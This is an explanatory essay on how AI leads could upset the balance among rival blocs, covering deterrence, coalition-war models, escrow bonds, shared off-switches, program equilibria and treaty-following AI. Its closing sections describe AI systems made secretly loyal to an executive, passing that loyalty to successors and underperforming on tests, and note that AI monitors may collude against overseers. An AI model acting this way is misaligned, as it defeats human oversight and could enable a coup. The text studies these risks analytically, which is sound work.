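If A could never disarm B, B would have much less reason to attack A. However far ahead A got in AI, B could still destroy A's cities if A tried to end B's independence.

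Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. With what they call subnuclear dominance, A could cripple B's power grid by cyberattack or overwhelm its army with better drones, but B would keep its nuclear deterrent. With a strategic monopoly, A could neutralise the deterrent too. A's sensors might reveal B's submarines wherever they were in the ocean. Its AI systems might locate every mobile missile launcher, and an effective missile defence could intercept any missiles that survived A's first strike. A might also deceive B's commanders so that they did not know they were under attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

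According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, whose theory of war was discussed earlier, argued in 2025 that countermeasures could thwart these approaches and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Sceptics also note that a brilliant design must still go through procurement and production before it becomes a weapon. Other writers expect spies to make any lead short-lived. AI might even make nuclear forces easier to protect in some respects. The record of missile defence so far supports the sceptics. The United States spent heavily on its Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War but never got a shield that would stop every missile.

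The usual reply is that none of this matters much against an opponent far cleverer than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence on either side, because someone who cannot imagine what a superintelligence would do also has no good grounds for saying that it would succeed.

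To take over, A would need to be nearly certain of destroying or blocking everything B has, since a few surviving warheads could kill millions of A's people. That is much harder than building the best AI. The sceptics therefore seem right about a modest lead, but nobody knows whether they are right about a very large one. B could still be in danger in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. B may also find A's subnuclear dominance bad enough to fight over, if it expects A to use it in every dispute too small to be worth a nuclear war.

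### Two against one

Since B and C together have 55 percent of the capacity, they may be able to stop A without being sure what it wants. A related idea in AI safety appears in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which considers whether humans could compete with AI systems that have bad aims. (The argument against honest deals in the previous section has a similar name but is a different argument.) The assumption is that whatever such an AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. If people hold 99 percent of the world's resources and the AI holds 1 percent, they can act like 99 groups that each copy it, and should expect to keep their 99 percent. They can also do better, because a majority can join together and shut the minority down.

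Christiano worried about actors without scruples. A bloc willing to threaten civilians has options that a decent rival will not copy. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. B would have the same difficulty if A kept its strategy secret. Copying would also fail if bigger economies grew faster than smaller ones, as in Tom Davidson's formula, because B would fall behind even if it did everything A did.

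Stopping A by majority is no more reliable. A majority against A needs both B and C, so A has to deceive only one of them. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of seeing through A's reassurances, the chance that both do is only 64 percent. A may not have to deceive either of them if it can buy one off. Christiano mentions a similar danger, that people might hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If C handed its resources to A, A's side would have 70 percent.

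If the coalition won, C would then be alone with a stronger B. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) analyses this situation for three members of a ruling junta. Its model is not meant to address wars between states directly, but Polborn and Polborn expect the methods to be useful there. Each member has a share of power and, as long as there is peace, receives an equal share of the benefits, so a member with 40% of the power gets 40% of the benefits. If attackers with combined strength *a* fight defenders with combined strength *d*, the attackers win with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α). The exponent α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. A side with twice its opponent's strength wins two times out of three if α is 1, and eight times out of nine if α is 3. The losers are out of the game. No member can make a binding promise to spare an ally, and whenever α is above 1, the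 stronger of the last two attacks the other.

In an older model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, the stronger side always wins. The weaker ally knows it would be the next victim, so it refuses to join, and mutual distrust keeps the peace. Polborn and Polborn found that this peace can break down when chance affects who wins. If three blocs are equally strong and α is 2, two allies beat the third four times out of five, and each then has an even chance of beating the other. Each ally therefore has a 40 percent chance of ending up with everything, compared with a one-third share in peace. So they form the coalition, although each knows that the other will turn on it.

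The three blocs here are less equal. Putting their shares through the rules of the model gives these results:

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace (share of the benefits) | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| α = 3: B attacks A, C joins B | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| α = 3: B attacks A, C stays out | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| α = 1.8: A attacks C, B stays out | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| α = 1.8: A attacks C, B joins C | 41% | 34% | 25% |

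Outside the first row, the percentages are each bloc's chance of being the last one left. With α at 3, C would refuse an invitation to attack A, because 24 percent is less than the 25 percent it has in peace. It would refuse at any α above 1. But B can attack without asking. Once the fighting has begun, C can no longer choose peace. Its chance is 24 percent if it joins B and 20 percent if it stays out, so it joins. Polborn and Polborn prove that this happens whenever the three blocs differ in strength, none has half the total and α is large enough.

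When α is 1.8, A attacks C. B could save C but prefers to let the other two fight and then take on the winner, even though that will probably be A. Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in Rome in 36 BC, when Octavian removed Lepidus, the weakest of the three rulers, while Mark Antony stood by. Octavian then defeated Antony. A doesn't need to deceive B in this case, so the weaker blocs will not always unite against the strongest.

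The model assumes that each bloc's strength stays the same during peace, so it leaves out what B and C fear most, which is that A will pull ahead. If C thinks this is happening, peace is worth less to it than 25 percent. With α at 3, a 6 percent chance that A will otherwise take over and leave C with nothing is enough to make C accept B's invitation after all.

It also leaves out the damage war does, which should make everyone more careful but may not preserve peace. Polborn and Polborn give an example with shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent in which peace holds when war does no damage. If war between evenly matched sides is very destructive, however, the two strongest would leave each other alone once the weakest was defeated. The strongest can therefore profit by attacking the weakest while the second strongest stays out.

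### The price of trusting nobody

If B and C always attack first, a peaceful leader suffers exactly as much as a deceiver. With the earlier payoffs and one power-maximizer among every five leaders, always attacking leaves B and C 8 units worse off on average than waiting would, and it halves a peaceful leader's payoff. They may also attack over a danger that does not exist, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

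The policy also removes a reason for restraint, because a leader that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by slowing down or keeping its data centres vulnerable. Its best hope may be to get through the dangerous period before B and C are ready, which is also what a power-maximizing leader would do.

Openness becomes dangerous for the same reason. Suppose A is peaceful and has just made a breakthrough. If it tells B and C, they learn that they have little time left to act, and inspectors who see how advanced A is will also see which buildings to hit. If A says nothing and nobody finds out, B and C have no new reason to strike. A could therefore hide the breakthrough only to avoid a war. If B's spies then discover it, B will find it very hard to believe that A hid it for that reason.

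## The case that a peaceful faction can prove its intentions

A peaceful leader can reassure its rivals without convincing them that it is good. B and C could stop worrying about A's motives if A would lose more than it gained from a takeover, or if it had no means of carrying one out. Burning wealth fails as a signal because a peaceful leader and a power-seeking one would lose the same amount. A could instead agree to a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, or give up the power to break its word.

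### A bond in place of a sacrifice

Suppose A deposits something worth 40 units with a third party, which keeps the deposit if A takes over and returns it otherwise. In the payoffs used so far, a power-maximizing leader gets 100 from a takeover and 60 from peace. Losing the deposit reduces the takeover payoff to 60, so the leader no longer has a reason to prefer it. A peaceful leader gets its deposit back and ends up with 60, whereas burning the 40 units would have left it with 20.

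Patell and Guest prove the general result. An aggressive state keeps the peace if the penalty m is at least V_D, the extra it would gain by exploiting its advantage (40 in the illustration). Both types then offer the bond, so B and C still learn nothing about A's type. This is pooling again, but it is harmless here because both types keep the peace even once the lead is decisive.

Strictly speaking, then, the bond proves nothing about A's intentions. Patell and Guest found one exception, though it probably applies to few leaders. A power-maximizing leader might fear being overtaken so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. With the illustration's numbers, such a leader would refuse a bond of more than 70 and a peaceful leader would accept it, so B and C could tell them apart.

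A large enough bond should also help with the type shift problem. Patell and Guest assume that a leader that turns aggressive will take over, and conclude that even this kind of signal can fail if A's aims are likely to change. That seems too pessimistic, because new rulers would face the same penalty as the old ones. The bond fails only if the new rulers want a takeover more than anyone allowed for when setting its size.

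A more serious difficulty is that the bond must grow with the value of a takeover. If AI raises that value from 100 units to 1,000 while peace is still worth 60, the bond has to be 940, more than fifteen times what A gets from peace. A is unlikely to own anything worth that much when it signs. The bond must also be larger if A might take over without losing it. If a takeover is worth 100 units and A has a four-in-five chance of losing the bond, the bond has to be 50 units instead of 40.

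An optimist can reply that AI will make peace more valuable too. If A could expect 900 units from a booming world economy by staying peaceful, a bond of 100 would be enough to deter it from seizing a prize of 1,000. The size of the bond needed depends on how much more A would get by ruling the others than by living beside them, and nobody knows how AI will change that difference.

### Reputation and law

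*Tying hands* means taking a step that will harm the signaller later if it breaks a promise, but not if it keeps it. The simplest such step is for A's rulers to vow publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty. If they break the vow, voters and foreign governments hold it against them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that the prospect of such reputational damage can make assurances credible. But voters may not punish a government for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if they gain from the deception, and foreign governments can do little to a country that already dominates them.

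Markets might make breaking an agreement more harmful to the side that breaks it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, models two leaders who must each convince the other that they will not cheat when carrying out an agreement. If firms under intense competition make costly enough adjustments because they expect cooperation, a leader who really wants to cooperate can show it simply by saying so. For example, A's manufacturers might close plants at home and rely on suppliers in B. A's rulers would then damage their own economy by breaking the agreement. This seems more useful for trade deals than for promises about takeover, because if A conquered B, it could keep the suppliers.

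Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States could give Congress more control over *first strikes*, by which they mean nuclear or non-nuclear attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Congress must approve a formal war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking. They are supposed to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days, but in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. A law that made the president consult Congress before using force would give opponents of a takeover a chance to object, and a president who ignored them would suffer more politically.

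Much would depend on the wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack that disabled B's military in an afternoon without using soldiers would meet neither condition. Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but exceptions allow him to tell only a few senior members or to delay the notice. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. They propose a fixed deadline for notice and stricter reporting on secret weapons programmes that use AI. They admit that such rules could backfire by leading rivals to think the weapons are nearly ready.

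Laws like these could reassure B and C that an ordinary president could not quietly start a takeover. They would offer little protection against a small group that controlled the strongest AI systems and no longer needed legislators or soldiers. A bloc without an independent legislature could not offer this assurance.

### Chips as hostages

A *reducible cost* is one that a state pays in advance and can partly recover through its later behaviour. The political scientist Kai Quek gives the example of bomb shelters, which cost money at once but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war, so building them makes its threats more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea so that a state recovers its money by keeping the peace. Their main proposal is *escrow*, in which an independent third party holds the money.

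If A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait for that date and then take over. Patell and Guest think AI chips could solve this problem. A could house many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for as long as it liked, so it would never need them back. If A broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after A passed an agreed milestone in AI. B and C would have those years to catch up or negotiate a new international order.

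Because of the power shift problem, the deposit may also matter less to A over time. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as A's economy grows, or choosing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a faction bent on ruling the world seems unlikely to hold back for fear of losing artefacts. Chips seem better, because they should become more valuable as AI improves. But once A has used them to design its weapons and has built those weapons, the threat of losing the chips will no longer restrain it.

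A dominant A might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B, so A would have to strike both places at once, which is harder than attacking B alone. A small neutral host might give in to A's threats. B would be more likely to resist them, but it might also seize the chips without provocation, so a peaceful A would have good reason to refuse B as host. A could spread the chips over several countries to reduce both dangers.

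### Weapons and AI systems that cannot attack

With a *foreclosure guarantee*, A takes some step that makes a takeover impossible or very hard, so B and C don't need to work out how much A would like to rule them.

*Active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons with a lock that lets them fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest set demanding conditions for them. B and C must be able to confirm that the weapons contain the lock, that A cannot remove it and that A is not building other weapons without it. The shields must make up so much of A's arsenal that A could not take over with the rest. It must also be impossible for either side to fool the lock. A might feed it false signs of an attack to free its weapons for a first strike, while B might hide a real attack so that A's weapons stayed locked. Today's leading AI systems would be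 poor judges of whether an attack was real, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, there is extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate them. Each side would also have a reason to argue for a test it secretly knew how to beat.

Simpler locks are harder to fool. A missile that disables itself on entering B's airspace only has to detect its own location. States already fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorized use, though these stop a rogue officer and not the government itself. But a lock based on location would not prevent a cyberattack or an influence operation.

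*Automatic degradation* would leave A able to attack but would punish an attack without anyone having to decide to. If sensors found good evidence of a first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of A's most important assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any party could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

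A false alarm could leave a peaceful A defenceless, and B might forge the evidence for that purpose. A could insist on an override to guard against this, but a power-maximizing A would then use the override when it attacked. It might also train new AI systems not connected to the mechanism.

A could also build the promise into its AI systems. Developers write documents called *model specifications* that describe how their systems should behave, and A could require these to include respect for other countries' sovereignty. At a minimum, this would be a public commitment, and anyone who wanted to use the systems for a takeover would have to change or get around the rules. Much more ambitiously, A could try to ensure that all its AI systems refuse to help with a takeover, whoever asks. That would even stop a small group that had seized control of the bloc, as long as it depended on those systems.

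Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse so reliably. People often get systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. B and C would also have to check that A's known systems follow the rule and that A has no others. A system that refuses to design weapons may still do ordinary research that people later turn into weapons, and a rule broad enough to prevent this could block much useful science.

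The rule must also survive from one generation to the next, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Each system would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard to achieve and dangerous if it succeeded. Developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a method for making a good principle permanent could also make a bad one permanent.

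### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept escrow, shields or automatic degradation today. They put more hope in combining many weaker measures, which they argue may be enough if rivals are unsure of A's aims and prospects.

In the illustration, B and C wait as long as they think the overall chance of a takeover is no more than one third. If they are certain that A is power-maximizing and that its lead will become decisive, A's safeguards have to stop two takeovers out of three. If they instead see an 80 percent chance that A is power-maximizing and a 50 percent chance that its lead will become decisive, the risk without safeguards is 40 percent, and safeguards that stop only one takeover in six would reduce it to a third. If B and C also expect to catch up eventually, A's restraint only has to last until they do.

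Combining safeguards is a good answer to the objection that every mechanism is imperfect. If three safeguards fail independently and each would stop one takeover in three, together they would stop about 70 percent, which is enough even for rivals who expect the worst. But the safeguards may well not fail independently, because a group that can remove the rules from A's AI systems can probably also keep Congress uninformed and mislead the people who inspect A's weapons.

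B and C also have to judge correctly how well the safeguards work. If they overestimate them, a deceiver gains most from their mistake.

### Concessions that a deceiver would not make

Bonds and shields can work without revealing anything about A's type. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied the more ambitious question of whether peaceful states can identify each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that they can if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

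Kydd's model has two rounds, with the first often played for lower stakes. In each round, two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate it with these payoffs:

| What happens to a state in one round | If it is peaceful | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
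| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts hostile and peaceful states equally, but a hostile state does better by exploiting a partner than by cooperating with it. A hostile state that cooperates in the first round therefore gives up a gain that a peaceful state never wanted, whereas burning money would be the same loss for both.

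Let t be the probability each state assigns to the other being peaceful, and let s be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. Suppose peaceful states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not.

- A hostile state that exploits its partner in the first round can expect 2ts, and nothing afterwards because it has exposed itself. If it pretends to be peaceful, it expects ts − (1 − t)s in the first round and 2t in the second, when it cheats. Pretending does not pay if s is at least 2t.
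- A peaceful state that cooperates can expect 2ts − (1 − t)s in the first round and 2t in the second. If it refuses to cooperate, it expects only ts. When t is below one half, cooperating is worth the risk if s is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t).

When t is one quarter and the first round is worth between half as much as the second and the same amount, peaceful states cooperate in the first round and hostile states do not. If the first round is worth less than that, hostile states lose little by cooperating and waiting for the more valuable second round. If it is worth more, peaceful states are too afraid to risk cooperating.

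Kydd emphasizes that some suitable level of stakes exists no matter how little the two sides trust each other, which contradicts the realist claim that states must always assume the worst. But the suitable range shrinks quickly as trust falls. At t = 10 percent, s must lie between 0.20 and 0.25. At 1 percent, it must lie between 0.0200 and about 0.0204, and no government can measure the value of a concession that precisely.

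For B and C, the last round is the moment when A could take over. With t at one quarter, A would have to make an earlier concession at least half as damaging to a deceiver as giving up a takeover. Trade privileges and troop withdrawals would fall far short of that. Yoder and Haynes mention later work, some of it their own, in which reassurance remains possible in theory even when power is shifting. In practice, A would probably have to give up part of its lead, for instance by pausing its most advanced project until its rivals caught up.

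### Sharing technology with the laggard

A could also reduce the danger of a race by giving away some of its technology. The preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard stops competing.

In each period, two states decide whether to fund research. Discoveries come by chance and add to a state's ordinary AI knowledge, which brings it economic and other benefits. One future discovery will produce transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which. The state that makes that discovery first benefits in every later period, and the other state is harmed. New technology sometimes causes accidents that hurt both.

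Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and they race. Both suffer fewer accidents under the pact, the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research.

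Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that does no research eventually falls too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it resumes research before that point. The leader expects that too and stops paying even earlier. Each side keeps finding reasons to quit sooner, until the deal fails. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats, so neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill.

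In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries. Higher stakes can make a pact possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm to the loser from 4 units per period to 1, the pact didn't hold at any gap, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share. If the benefits of ordinary AI are small, a laggard that is far behind drops out without any pact, and if they are very large, no pact is possible at any gap.

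The pact can still work when some secrecy is possible. Stafford and Trager tried a version in which the laggard could do research in secret, and found that the laggard sometimes had no reason to, for example when transformative AI was a long way off or accidents were likely. In another version, the leader could hide its discoveries. A pact was still possible if the leader had to hand over one piece of technology at regular intervals, but an honest leader that made no discoveries for a while might have nothing left to hand over and appear to be cheating.

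One real example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the superpowers added promises to help with civilian nuclear energy. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Some scholars doubt that technology sharing explains this, and there is evidence that countries that receive civilian help are more likely to seek weapons.

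The pact leaves much of B and C's fear unanswered, because the leader does not share its last discovery. It reaches transformative AI alone, the laggard suffers the harm of losing, and the game ends. The threat of a renewed race makes A's promise to share believable, but it cannot restrain A once the race is over. The pact would suit rivals who worry mainly about accidents or about missing the benefits of AI. It is also designed for two players, and A's lead over B might be small enough for a pact while its lead over C is too large.

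### Shared off-switches

Some proposals would prevent anyone from winning the race alone. The AI company Conjecture has suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium that would bring the most dangerous AI work under international control. In a more detailed scheme, a new international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites. Its early structure would follow the European Coal and Steel Community, which put key industries of countries recently at war under a common authority. Few factories can make advanced chips, so members could track the chips from the start. Each member would have a say over remote off-switches, and about 30 percent of the votes might be enough to shut the computers down, so that a majority could not protect a dangerous project. As a last resort, a member could bomb the sites, which would be far from any city.

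A power-maximizing leader might well join such a body, since it values living in peace at 60 and being stopped at 30. But once it joined, it would no longer have a private lead to exploit. B and C would keep their switches even if A's government changed, so the arrangement also handles the type shift problem better than any promise could.

The voting rule would be hard to get right. If votes were proportional to capacity, A with 45 percent and B with 30 could each use the switches alone, but C with 25 could not. If each bloc had one vote, any of them could do so. That would protect C, but it would also let C blackmail the others by threatening to shut down computers their economies had come to depend on.

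A peaceful leader may have little reason to accept joint control. It would lose its commercial lead as well as its power to take over, which might reduce the value of peace to it from 60 to 50. It would still prefer that to being stopped, so it would join if it expected an attack. But with the payoffs used here, B and C will wait if they think only one leader in five is power-maximizing, and A then does better by staying out. Joint control therefore appeals to a leader mainly when its rivals are afraid enough to attack but willing to negotiate first.

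Hidden chips could also defeat the scheme, because the off-switches would not reach them. Estimates suggest that better training methods make a given amount of computing power about three times as effective each year. Suppose the joint body pauses development for two years while A secretly keeps 5 percent of the world's capacity. If A's hidden team improves its methods at that rate, by the end of the pause it could do with those chips what would take 45 percent of the world's capacity today, which is A's entire present share.

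## The case that AI systems can guarantee agreements between rivals

Escrow and shared off-switches need an operator, and a leader strong enough to take over may be able to bully or bypass that operator. AI systems might do the job better. A government can change its mind about a promise, but engineers might one day build an AI that keeps to a rule no matter who is in office. If B and C could trust such a system with enough power to make A keep its promises, A's intentions would matter much less.

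*Freeing Thucydides*, a short 2026 essay, makes the case that AI systems can guarantee agreements between rivals. Its author calls it speculative and credits the central idea to Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research.

### The enforcer that great powers lack

A, B and C would all rather spend their weapons money on something else, but none dares to disarm first because of the commitment problem Fearon described.

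Within a country, strangers routinely make binding promises because the state punishes whoever breaks a contract. Rival powers have no such enforcer. It would have to detect and punish cheating, receive each side's secrets safely, and check that they are true. In 1904, Japan could have shown its war plans to such an enforcer, which could then have told the Russians that they were overconfident without telling them why.

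States have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of military force, and the members of the European Union have given up some sovereignty. Great powers have never done this on a global scale. An organisation strong enough to restrain one great power could probably also conquer the others, and its leaders would have loyalties and ambitions of their own.

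According to *Freeing Thucydides*, an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it will follow specific rules indefinitely. The rival blocs' own AI systems would do the technical work. These systems could inspect each other's weights and jointly train a successor to act as the enforcer, so that each side saw what went into it. The blocs could also hold the enforcer's weights in joint custody, for instance by encrypting them with a key split three ways, so that nobody could alter the system alone.

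For AI systems to guarantee an agreement, they must be able to reach a deal and humans must trust them. A ban on bargaining between AI systems would probably not last, because leaders who wanted a deal could negotiate in person or use a different AI. Rivals with opposed aims can still reach a deal. Suppose A and B each want to rule the whole world, A would win a war six times out of ten, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If the undamaged prize is worth 100, war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. A lottery with the same odds and no war is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both should prefer it if an enforcer can make the loser accept the result. The argument fails for rivals who value each other's losses as ends in themselves, but such rivals are probably rare.

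Small agreements might then grow quickly into large ones, because each side would rather settle the question of military force for good than leave it open to later challenges. A single authority would end up with all the world's weapons. The settlement might be unfair, because its terms would reflect how strong each bloc was when it signed. If the AI systems answered to political leaders personally rather than to their countries, a few rulers could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent. Even a perfect enforcer would guarantee B and C only what they had agreed to.

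### Programs that read each other

The mathematics behind this hope predates the essay. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once both defect and get 1 point each.

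Suppose that A and B each submit a computer program to play for them, and that each program reads the other before it chooses. Both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. They get 3 points each. If A submitted anything else, B's program would defect and A would get at most 1 point. The same holds for B, so neither has a reason to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium* in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the trick to McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

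Here, A and B need neither an outside enforcer nor the prospect of dealing with each other again. A cannot win B's cooperation and then defect, because B's program has already read what A's program will do.

But the rule is fragile, because one extra space in A's code would make the programs differ, and both would defect. B's program could instead run A's program to determine its choice, but if A's program also runs B's, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

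*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this with programs that search for a mathematical proof. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit such a program, since it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by the theorem that proof exists, and both programs find it.

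Real computers cannot search for ever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues put the theory into a form that a computer can check. They also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. This is good news for blocs willing to reveal something but not everything. But Duclaux and colleagues also warn that developers often use one AI system to check another, and that systems that know a lot about each other may cooperate against the people who rely on those checks.

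AI systems can already read simple strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models may well do better, but these were short scripts, and one mistake in eight is far too many for a treaty on which a country's survival depends.

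### Other ways for an AI to bind itself

Reading code is one of several mechanisms Leskelä considers in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI.

| Mechanism | How it could make a promise credible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each system examines how the other makes decisions | Modern AI systems are large and hard to interpret |
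| Arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether each side is sincere | It could cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | Systems that understand each other vouch for one another | The right links may not exist |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism reacts to events without a further decision | It cannot handle complicated terms or surprises |
| Delegation | A bloc hands the decision to an agent with different incentives | Rivals must still verify the agent's incentives |
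| Repeated dealings | Cheating costs the cheater later deals | It fails once one side can eliminate the other |

The arbitrator may be easier to accept than an armed enforcer, because it only has to report whether A means what it promises. Leskelä thinks the blocs could be fairly confident that nobody had biased it if systems of similar ability built it together. They could not meet that condition if one bloc were well ahead of its rivals. It is also unclear how much cleverer than A's system the arbitrator would have to be. Biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly don't understand how they work together. An arbitrator might have to judge an AI largely by its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

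In a network of trust, A and C might be unable to read each other's systems, but both could read B's. B could then vouch for each to the other, although this would give B considerable power over them. Automatic devices have a less encouraging history. The Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack on sensor readings alone, but told few outsiders, so the system can hardly have deterred anyone.

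Leskelä argues that verifying a promise takes effort and requires the other side's help. A rival will gladly help a faction prove its peaceful intentions, but has no reason to help it prove that a threat is serious. AI may therefore do more to help rivals make peaceful commitments than to help them blackmail each other.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes designing every AI agent a state uses to obey the government except where this would break a particular treaty. If state A signed a treaty banning attacks on state B's power grid, A's agents would still plan its defences and run its supply lines, but would refuse to attack the grid. The idea adapts *Law-Following AI*, which argues that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders.

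These agents would refuse to carry out a treaty violation, whereas sanctions punish a state only after it has committed one. The proposal is also meant to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. If B could confirm that all of A's agents followed the treaty, it would not need to know what A told them to do each day. But as with any rule built into A's AI systems, B would have to be sure about *all* of them, and the proposal does not yet cover agents that private companies deploy.

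### Is the code on display the code that runs?

In a program equilibrium, each program automatically receives the other's real code. Blocs have no such guarantee. Suppose A gives B what it says is a complete copy of its AI, and B finds nothing wrong with it. A may have altered the copy, or the copy may be genuine while A runs a different system elsewhere. A might also have arranged something in advance, such as an order to a weapons factory, that even an honest AI could not disclose because it was never given the information.

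A could run its AI on servers that a neutral party controls, so that B would know exactly which system was answering on them. But B could not learn by inspecting code whether A had other servers, and would have to find that out some other way.

Knowing that a system has the right weights is not enough to predict how it will behave. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues point out in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed forecast written as a story, that a company can train an AI to follow written rules but cannot look inside it to check whether the training worked. The company can only watch what the AI does and hope that the pattern continues. The proofs in a program equilibrium depend on short programs with exact rules, and nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large neural network.

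Later AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to understand, partly because this would let them make better deals. Leskelä considers this possible but expects the first very capable systems to be bad at proving their intentions even so. A's lead might become decisive while that is still true.

### An enforcer with a hidden master

An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than the people it is officially supposed to work for. In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought describes how a company's chief executive might create one. For now this would be difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice, and the deception that researchers can train into models is basic and easy to discover. But if AI systems replace the human researchers, the executive can order those systems to make the next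 generation secretly loyal. That generation then builds the loyalty into its successors, some of which eventually go to the army.

Forethought illustrates this with the fictional Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project. Each generation of his AI systems makes the next loyal to him, and no outside organisation can detect this loyalty. It soon spreads to the systems in the military's drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

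The military would test its AI before using it, but Forethought fears that auditors would miss a secret loyalty because their own AI was weaker than the developer's, or because they could not see enough of the system and its training data. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. None of this is certain, since detection methods will also improve.

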